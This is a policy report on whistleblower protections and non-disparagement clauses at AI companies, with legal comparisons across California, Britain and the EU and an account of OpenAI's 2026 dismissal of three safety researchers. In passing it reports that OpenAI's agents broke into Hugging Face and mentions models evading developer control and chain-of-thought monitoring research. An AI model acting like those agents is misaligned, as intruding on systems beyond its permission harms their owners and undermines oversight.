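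The employees have good reason to want the amendment, because a later executive could withdraw the promise and someone who left two years ago may never have seen an internal message. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from a Polish technology site, also notes that promising not to use a term is different from deleting it. British law already voids the clause wherever it would stop a protected disclosure, but an opinion about military contracts may not qualify as one. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may have just left old standard wording in place, but staff who fear the clause will keep quiet whatever the reason for it.

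Google, however, had told the Future of Life Institute a year earlier that its clauses limited only public disclosure and explicitly exempted internal reports and reports to regulators. If Kirsch described his 2024 agreement correctly, that exemption was either in another document or missing. A drafter should put the exemption in the same paragraph as the restriction, where a worried employee will look for it.

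### Does a company need a clause against criticism?

Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against false statements that damage it, and a confidentiality agreement protects its secrets. A non-disparagement clause also lets the company restrict true criticism and honest opinion. Defamation suits are slow and hard to win, while a breach of contract is simple to prove. Companies could cite this as a reason to use the clause, but it is also why the clause frightens people who have said nothing false.

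A non-disparagement clause is easiest to justify in the settlement of an individual dispute, where both sides may want the argument to end. The clause should then bind the company as well, so that it cannot criticize someone who is barred from replying. Transformer reports that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, the company's policy and communications staff denounced the book on social media, and the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. On stage in London in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

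Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After people discussed them publicly in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements. AIWI describes the promise not to enforce them once in general terms and once as limited to staff who raise safety concerns. A former employee is safer assuming the narrower version until they have a written release.

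The best rule is to have no standard non-disparagement clause, for either current or former staff. A company that wants one for settlements should make it mutual, give it an end date and exempt statements about risk. It should never make earned pay depend on silence or require the agreement itself to be kept secret. If old contracts contain such a clause, the company should write to everyone who signed and release them from it.

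A company has a better argument for restricting what people say while they still work there, since a team works badly if its members attack each other in public. But a ban on criticising the company is a poor way to prevent that. A Google researcher who posted about Google what Hubinger posted about Anthropic could breach both the old and the new terms. A rule against harassing or insulting colleagues would protect the team without stopping that post.

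### Reporters and social media

Many employers have sensible reasons for wanting staff to get permission before they speak to a reporter. Reporters may present an engineer's remark as the company's position, an engineer may not realise that a fact is confidential, and a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about publicity.

The press office usually decides which comments to approve, and its job is to make the company look good. Suppose half of a company's researchers are worried and half are not, and the press office approves nine in ten reassuring comments but only one in ten worried ones. The public will then hear nine reassurances for every warning, even though nobody has lied and each decision might look reasonable by itself.

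A better rule is that staff need permission only when they speak for the company. When they speak for themselves, they must say so and leave out confidential information. This will sometimes embarrass the company, and some staff will misjudge what is confidential. To help them, the employer can offer an optional check by the security team. The team should answer within a working day and look only for secrets. A compulsory check would turn into an approval system, and if the press office ran the check, it would soon start editing the tone.

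The same rule should apply to a post on X, a podcast and a conversation with a reporter. A separate social-media policy tends to add vague duties, such as being respectful or protecting the brand, that in effect restore the ban on criticism. None of the rules on speaking out should cover internal discussion. The Google staff who posted the "1984" emoji were talking to colleagues, and punishing them would teach others to complain elsewhere.

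Leaks and public comment need separate rules. Telling a reporter "I think we are moving too fast" differs from handing over an unpublished test report, because it reveals an opinion rather than a document. Staff need to know in advance which of these the company will punish. The question became urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed staff for alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

### Reviewing papers before publication

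Research papers are also public statements about risk, and the employer usually sees them before publication. Some review is necessary because a paper can reveal a training method, an unreleased product or working instructions for misuse, and its authors may be too close to the work to notice.

Review causes harm when it extends to a paper's conclusions. In December 2020 Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Google said she then resigned, but Gebru said Google dismissed her. AIWI's *AI Companies* mentions other claims that Google wrongfully dismissed people for speaking up about research misconduct, which the company tried to have thrown out before settling.

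Selective publication is harder to see. If a company publishes the papers in which its safeguards work and holds back those in which they fail, the public will get the wrong impression even if every published paper is accurate. The model standard's clause on omissions would cover a failure left out of a paper, but not a whole paper that was held back. An employer can reduce the problem by keeping a register of submitted papers, with the reason for each refusal, and letting its board read it.

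A drafter also has to decide who reviews papers, on what grounds they can object and how long they have. A closed list of grounds, such as trade secrets, security, personal data and dangerous technical detail, protects authors better than a general power to object. The company then can't block a paper for poor quality, but peer reviewers can. Without a deadline, a reviewer can block a paper by never answering, so silence after, say, 30 days should count as consent. A reviewer hurried by the deadline may refuse just to be safe, so authors need to be able to appeal to somebody outside their own management.

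An employer's rules could also give staff authors the right to state whether the company asked for cuts and whether the cuts changed the findings. AI companies' terms with outside testers suggest this safeguard. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that evaluators who test a model before release need its approval to publish results from that period. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published after such a review and added a note that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. If a staff author left out such a note, readers would know to ask why.

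### OpenAI's policy, step by step

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is the fullest public example of such a policy at an AI company. It replaced a three-page version published in October 2024. The easiest way to judge it is to consider how it would apply to a researcher who thinks the company is about to release a model without enough testing.

OpenAI sorts concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society, and OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process. The researcher's worry clearly fits the definition of an AI safety concern. It might also fit the definition of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of OpenAI's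 policies on safe development.

OpenAI uses the usual good-faith test of reasonable belief. The person must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. People who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading are not protected. These rules don't settle the case of someone who is sincere but careless, and so has neither a reasonable belief nor an intent to deceive. A drafter should address that case explicitly and probably protect the person, because people who expect the company to judge their reasoning will wait until they are certain before they speak.

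OpenAI recommends that researchers with a safety concern start with ordinary discussion among colleagues, because it says such questions need a lot of context. Researchers can also go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who wrote. Someone reporting misconduct has more options, including managers, HR, the legal department and security investigators.

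The next steps depend on whether a report is labelled as misconduct or as a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to provide an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. It sets no deadline for a safety concern. Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can pass the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

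The difference makes some sense, because a disagreement about safety often has no culprit and may take more than a month to resolve. But acknowledging an email takes no longer when it concerns safety, and the release that worries the researcher may be a week away. The arrangement also gives staff a reason to accuse a colleague of an intentional breach when they only want somebody to look at the tests again. A better policy would acknowledge both kinds of report within two days and answer a concern about a release before the release goes ahead.

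OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, and people who retaliate face penalties up to dismissal. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who wanted to retaliate would present it as one of these. A drafter could require the manager to show that the criticism began before the employee raised the concern, or that anyone else would have received the same criticism.

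The researcher may also report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and is protected from retaliation for doing so in good faith. The authorities include the SEC, Congress, the California Attorney General's hotline and any agency that enforces the law or is legally authorised to receive reports. This is the strongest part of the policy, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, which might understand the problem better than any of these authorities.

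Finally, the researcher might tell the public. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", and the company expects colleagues to report conduct that may break its policies. Outside an appendix for the European Union, the policy does not protect any public statement. It does not forbid statements that reveal no secrets, such as an opinion posted on X, but most US employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law prevents it.

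Staff in EU countries where OpenAI has 50 or more employees get more protection, because EU law requires it. According to the appendix, the law may protect public disclosure, for example to the media, if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or going to an authority would risk retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The same disclosure could therefore be protected in one office and not in another.

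In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protected disclosures to outside parties, in answer to a question that named journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators. But its attached note mentioned only government agencies, and its 2026 policy matches the note.

A drafter can fill the gap with one sentence: "We will not penalise anyone for a public statement about the risks of AI, including our own models, that discloses no confidential information and that the speaker does not know to be false." It is harder to write a rule for statements that disclose confidential information. The signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn, 11 of whom worked or had worked at OpenAI, asked companies not to retaliate against staff who share risk-related confidential information. On its own, that would leave each employee to decide which secrets the public needs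 to know. Spider's Web argues that a critic inside a company is not automatically impartial and may lack the full context. The EU conditions are a reasonable compromise, since they usually require people to try another route before going public. A company that extended them to every office would lose little except the freedom to treat staff differently from one office to another.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of them, although OpenAI says it had begun the revision before it received them. AIWI listed the 2-day and 30-day targets among the main improvements but did not mention that they apply only to misconduct. It also found that the policy still lacked, among other things, a right of appeal, monitoring of how the system performs, and binding language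 that an employee could enforce in court. If the promise against retaliation is only voluntary, it may not help an employee who loses their job.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary commitments on testing and safeguarding its models as they become more capable. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic had other, unpublished policies for violations of law and other misconduct.

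Anthropic staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The officer is an expert, but the executive responsible for compliance therefore receives the reports of non-compliance. OpenAI's choice of a Compliance team is better on this point, although AIWI doubts the team's independence. Anthropic did better on monitoring. It promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, and AIWI knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly promised this.

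Anthropic (2026) released a revised version internally in February and posted it on 24 March. The new version has more reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone. Anthropic also aligned it with the recently adopted version 3.0 of the scaling policy.

That alignment shows the weakness of tying protection to a company's own commitments. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. When a company deletes a commitment, staff can no longer report a breach of it, and the deletion itself is not a breach. Coxon's complaint that the company was taking part in a reckless race would not have qualified under either version, because he was objecting to what the commitments allowed. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* does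 describe a separate forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services. A drafter would do better to start with OpenAI's broad definition of a safety concern and add Anthropic's monitoring.

### What other companies publish, and how outsiders rate it

Google's public rules are in its code of conduct, and it told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. After the DeepMind resignations, it told the BBC that staff have dedicated channels and that strict policies prevent retaliation, Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports. xAI described a non-public policy that covers only violations of law, so it would not cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous model. Meta has not published its policy either. The institute's July 2026 index gave Meta's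 policy reasonable marks for quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Neither the index nor AIWI's ratings cover Microsoft.

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, since joined by more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI rates a company at Level 0 if it states that it has a policy, Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and Level 2 if it publishes evidence of how the policy works, such as the number of reports and complaints of retaliation. The table on AIWI's campaign page puts OpenAI at Level 1 and the other five rated companies at Level 0, but it predates Anthropic's publication of a partial policy in December 2025. AIWI then announced a change in Anthropic's level and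 counted it as the second major AI company to publish.

AIWI states that it rates openness and does not assess the quality of a policy, the culture around it or past retaliation. A company could publish a bad policy and still reach Level 1. The ratings also don't cover contracts, so a contract that banned criticism for life would not affect a company's level. The scale is generous even on openness. AIWI's description of Level 1 includes a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights, which AIWI found missing from OpenAI's policy.

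The Future of Life Institute asks about contracts but relies on what companies disclose. By AIWI's account, the institute's index in January 2026 gave Google 7 out of 10 for its handling of non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, the same as OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. Nine months later, DeepMind staff read their contracts and found that the ban on disparagement lasted for life.

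## Laws that override a private code

A company's ban on speaking out binds staff only as far as the law allows. Courts can refuse to enforce such a ban, and some agencies can penalise an employer for writing one. Most laws that limit these bans protect only reports to the employer or the authorities. Britain and the EU also protect some statements to the press and the public, and US labour law protects some public complaints about working conditions. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains governments, so it does not help someone dismissed by a private company.

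### California's rules for AI developers

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against staff for certain reports. The developer also may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that prevents those reports, so it can break the law by adopting such a clause even if it never enforces it.

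The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". According to Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2025), this means that a model is foreseeably likely to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

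Much of what worries staff falls below that threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would rarely involve 50 casualties in one incident.

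Protection also depends on the person's job. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can safely report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees" can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition the institute finds ambiguous. An engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, although early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also does not cover a researcher in London with a British contract, even if the model was built in San Francisco.

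Under SB 53, a covered employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include reporters, private evaluators or the public, so SB 53 does not override a company's rule against talking to the press.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. OpenAI's published policy sets no timetable for updates on safety concerns, so the statute adds one for concerns about catastrophic danger. The statute sets no deadline for resolving them.

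An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The employee has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

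### Britain

Part IVA of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers workers in every industry. A disclosure of information qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. Disclosures about crimes, breaches of legal duties and cover-ups can also qualify.

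Section 43J makes any agreement void "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the clause stays in force, so the lifetime ban in some Google DeepMind contracts still applies to anything that isn't a protected disclosure.

The conditions get stricter as the audience widens. A worker who tells the employer has to meet no further test. One who tells a regulator on the government's list must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's field. To tell the press or the public under section 43G, the worker must hold the same belief about its truth, must not be acting for personal gain and must be behaving reasonably in all the circumstances. In addition, at least one of these must apply:

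- the worker has already told the employer or a listed regulator;
- the worker reasonably expects punishment for telling them;
- no listed regulator covers the matter, and the worker reasonably expects the employer to conceal or destroy the evidence.

Section 43H drops that last requirement when the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". Human extinction would seem to qualify, but the worker still needs information. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific fact to be capable of showing the wrong. "AI could kill everyone" probably does not. "The model gave working instructions in 12 of our 40 tests" does. (The figures are invented.)

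A worker can complain to an employment tribunal about any detriment that follows a protected disclosure, and dismissal for making one is unfair (*Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor*, Court of Appeal, 2017). Britain will also void agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination. The change starts in September 2027, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, and will not apply to existing agreements.

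### The EU whistleblower directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires EU member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act, from 2 August 2026. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A researcher who knows that such a company skipped this work therefore has a breach to report, but a belief that the whole industry is moving too fast is not a report of a breach.

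Staff may report to the employer or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for reports to its AI Office. OpenAI's EU appendix takes its conditions for public disclosure from Article 15. Staff may go public if an earlier report brought no timely action, if there is an imminent or manifest danger, or if they have good reason not to trust the authorities with a report. The earlier report must have gone to an authority, which normally has three months to act. An ignored complaint to a manager therefore does not meet this condition by itself, although it does meet one of the British conditions.

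Under Article 21, people who break a confidentiality agreement are not liable if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. Article 24 stops employers from contracting out of these rights, and OpenAI could not remove any of them by deleting its appendix.

### US labour and securities law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees in most of the private sector who act together over working conditions, with or without a union. This protection can extend to public posts. The Act excludes contractors, supervisors and managers, and therefore some senior researchers, and it generally does not protect employees who speak only for themselves.

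To be protected by the National Labor Relations Act, a public statement has to show its link to the workplace. In a 1953 case, television technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets calling their station's programmes second-class, without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. A group of AI researchers who post "our model is unsafe" would be in a similar position. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they wrote "the company has cut the safety team and is punishing people who object". The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, changed its test for workplace rules in 2004, 2017 and 2023, so a drafter needs to check the current one.

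The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. The rule protects only communication with the SEC. It would cover a report about a dangerous AI model only if the company may have misled investors, for example by telling them that the model had passed a test it failed.

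Since 2016, federal trade-secrets law has given people immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Many contracts mention this immunity in small print.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal statute protects private-sector AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only for government employees. They name New York as the exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegality. New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

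The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Protected recipients would include regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people at the company who could act on the report, but again not the press or the public. Staff could not sign these rights away, and anyone who won a case would get their job back with double back pay.

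The bill is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the end of November. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and several of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

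Congress could also override state laws such as SB 53. Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI safety bill in September, and its head of federal affairs said the draft would leave whistleblower laws to the states. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the statement and objects to much else in the draft.

### One post, three legal systems

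Suppose a researcher who tests models for biological risks posts on X under her own name: "The company says this model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. It did in our June tests, and we released it anyway." She has not raised the matter with anyone first. The company dismisses her for revealing confidential results.

In California she would probably lose. SB 53 does not protect her disclosure because she made it to the public, and labour law probably does not protect her either because she acted alone to criticise a product. If she had urged people to support a bill, she could try a California law that stops employers from controlling their employees' political activities. The company would answer that it had punished her for publishing test results rather than for her politics. It could also sue her for breaking the confidentiality agreement.

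In Britain she would have a real chance, because her post gives specific facts about a danger to health. Since she reported to nobody before posting, she would have to persuade the tribunal that the failure was exceptionally serious, or that she had reasonably expected punishment for reporting it. It would be harder to show that it was reasonable to tell everyone on X instead of a regulator or one journalist. If she succeeded, section 43J would void the confidentiality clause for this disclosure.

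If an AI company dismissed an employee after she said publicly that it had released a model without dealing with a serious risk it had found, a court in an EU state would first look for a breach of EU law. Such a release may well break the AI Act. She would then argue that the danger was imminent or manifest, which is plausible for a model already in public use. The employer would have to prove that it dismissed her for some other, justified reason.

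The outcome is sensitive to small changes in the facts.

| Change | California | Britain | EU state applying the directive's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes only "I think this model is dangerous" | Still loses | Probably loses, for lack of information | Probably loses, for lack of a breach |
| She told her manager four months earlier and nothing happened | SB 53 protects the report but not the post | A much stronger case | Little change, since she had not gone to an authority |
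| The danger is real but the company broke no law | Still loses | Little change | Loses |
| She sends the results to an official body and posts nothing | Wins if she told the Attorney General or a federal authority and the danger meets SB 53's threshold | Wins if the body is on the government's list for that danger | Wins if she reasonably suspected a breach |

States may go further than the directive. Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, also protects disclosures about dangers to health or safety when no law has been broken. An honest mistake about the tests would not necessarily defeat her case in any of the three places, because protection under each law depends on what she reasonably believed. In Britain, however, she could lose protection if she bet against the company's shares before posting.

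In California, an employee who reported to her manager before posting publicly might get little protection from that report. She could show that it contributed to her dismissal, but the post would give the company an independent reason for firing her, which it needs for its defense.

### Whether an unenforceable clause does harm

Company lawyers sometimes defend a broad ban by arguing that a court would narrow it anyway. They add that rewriting thousands of old contracts costs money, that a broad clause saves the company from having to predict every case, and that an employee who really needs to speak can ask a lawyer. This defence has some merit, and British law partly reflects it, since section 43J voids the part of a ban that goes too far but sets no penalty for drafting it.

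Staff have to decide whether to sign before any court rules on the terms. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in shares at stake when he refused OpenAI's exit terms. A colleague in the same position who saw only a 1 in 20 chance that the company could lawfully take the shares would still face an expected cost of almost $100,000 for speaking out, plus legal fees, with no financial gain. Most people would sign and stay quiet, so the company would never have to defend the clause in court.

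The US SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. KBR paid $130,000 to settle, although the SEC knew of no instance in which it had enforced the warning. SB 53 likewise bans adopting a forbidden rule, whether or not the rule is enforced, and requires courts to consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to order a temporary remedy.

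An exemption should name the people and bodies staff may report to: "Nothing in this agreement stops you from reporting a danger or a suspected breach of the law to the Attorney General, the SEC, a regulator or Congress, and you do not need to tell us." A clause saying that the policy applies "except where prohibited by law" is not enough, since few engineers know what the law prohibits. Contracts for Britain and the EU should add that the law sometimes protects public disclosure too.

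### Rules that members impose on one another

An association that writes speech rules usually has to consider competition law, because its members may be competitors, and an agreement among competitors can be illegal even if each could have adopted the same rule alone. A single employer can write most such rules without this concern.

The leading US case concerns the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose standards for public statements are described earlier. Its code also forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would produce shoddy and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a profession may not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself harms the public. The Court also upheld an order barring the society from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. An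 association that uses its ethics code to suppress competition can therefore lose some of its freedom to speak.

A requirement that members' statements about risk be truthful is fairly safe. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) the Supreme Court refused to condemn restrictions on dentists' advertising without a fuller inquiry, because they might have prevented misleading claims. Drafters of a code for AI companies should be much more careful with three other rules:

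- Members must not criticise the safety of each other's models. Safety is one of the things customers compare, so this would protect weak products.
- Members must all withhold certain test results. In 1986 the Court condemned an agreement among Indiana dentists to withhold X-rays from insurers, although they said it protected patients.
- Members must not hire people whom another member dismissed for speaking out. In 2010 the US Justice Department forced Google, Apple and other companies to drop agreements not to approach each other's staff.

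Safety concerns may well motivate such rules, but after the engineers' case they are a weak defence if a rule works by reducing competition. Congress could grant an exemption. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who says AI executives support an exemption, answered "no, no, no" to it and related proposals on 30 September. EU judges give professional bodies slightly more room. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants as reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law.

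An association also has to expel people fairly. English courts treat its rules as a contract and decide for themselves what the words mean. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a guild fined a member for "unfair competition" over a fairground pitch and expelled him when he did not pay. The Court of Appeal held that his conduct could not amount to unfair competition and struck down the decision. Courts could examine an AI researcher's expulsion for bringing the profession into "disrepute" in the same way. They also expect the member to know the charge, have a chance to answer it and face an unbiased panel.

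US courts are more reluctant to intervene in private associations, although they commonly check that a body followed its own rules. California goes further where membership matters to a person's livelihood. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the state's Supreme Court required notice of the reasons and a fair opportunity to respond, even for a rejected applicant. That would help a researcher only if exclusion seriously damaged their career, and it is doubtful that exclusion from the ACM would. Antitrust law does not guarantee a hearing either. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that an expulsion without a hearing is not automatically illegal, and that the association's market power, or its control of something competitors need, matters more.

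## Disciplining staff for outside contacts: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Most US employees work at will, so the fairness of a dismissal depends mostly on the procedure the company chooses. Outsiders rarely see that procedure, but they have seen part of it in the case of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. The three published their side, OpenAI replied, and reporters reconstructed much of the rest.

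### The leak inquiry

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes while it reasons. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper urging developers to keep those notes readable. Wang, a co-author of the paper, co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

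All three had been speaking publicly, and Mowshowitz quotes recent posts by each of them in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what happened next. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR investigate and made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he sent Greenblatt a proposal, with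 company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

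OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. Police had arrested a man only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### The two accounts

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. In it they answered the accusations they had heard. The table sets their answers beside the reasons they say OpenAI gave them in person.

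| | Reason the researcher heard | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | Signal was an unapproved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | Senior people supported the work, he checked with his managers and he removed sensitive details | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
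| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by accident | The access itself was not the problem |

The three also denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody had raised it with them.

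OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. They said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

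Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt, that they used Signal, or that Wang could open the executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company improperly, whether the rules were clear, and whether the researchers' advocacy played any part. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it means, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Presumably they are not counting what OpenAI had agreed to show METR, and the dispute may depend on what that agreement covered.

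### Five tests of fair discipline

An employer can reach the right result by a bad procedure. Outsiders can judge much of the procedure OpenAI followed, but not whether the dismissals were right.

Before the conduct at issue, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns already listed unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. That rule would cover telling an outsider how Astra works, but it would not tell Korbak which app to use with METR's contractor. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation while it was under way. An app can also be unapproved without being forbidden. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. That agreement weakens the claim that the policies were already clear.

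The researchers had some chance to answer the charge. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him, so Balesni knew of one suspicion a week before his dismissal. But Korbak says nobody told him what he had said or done, or when, so he could deny leaking in general but could not show that a particular message was harmless.

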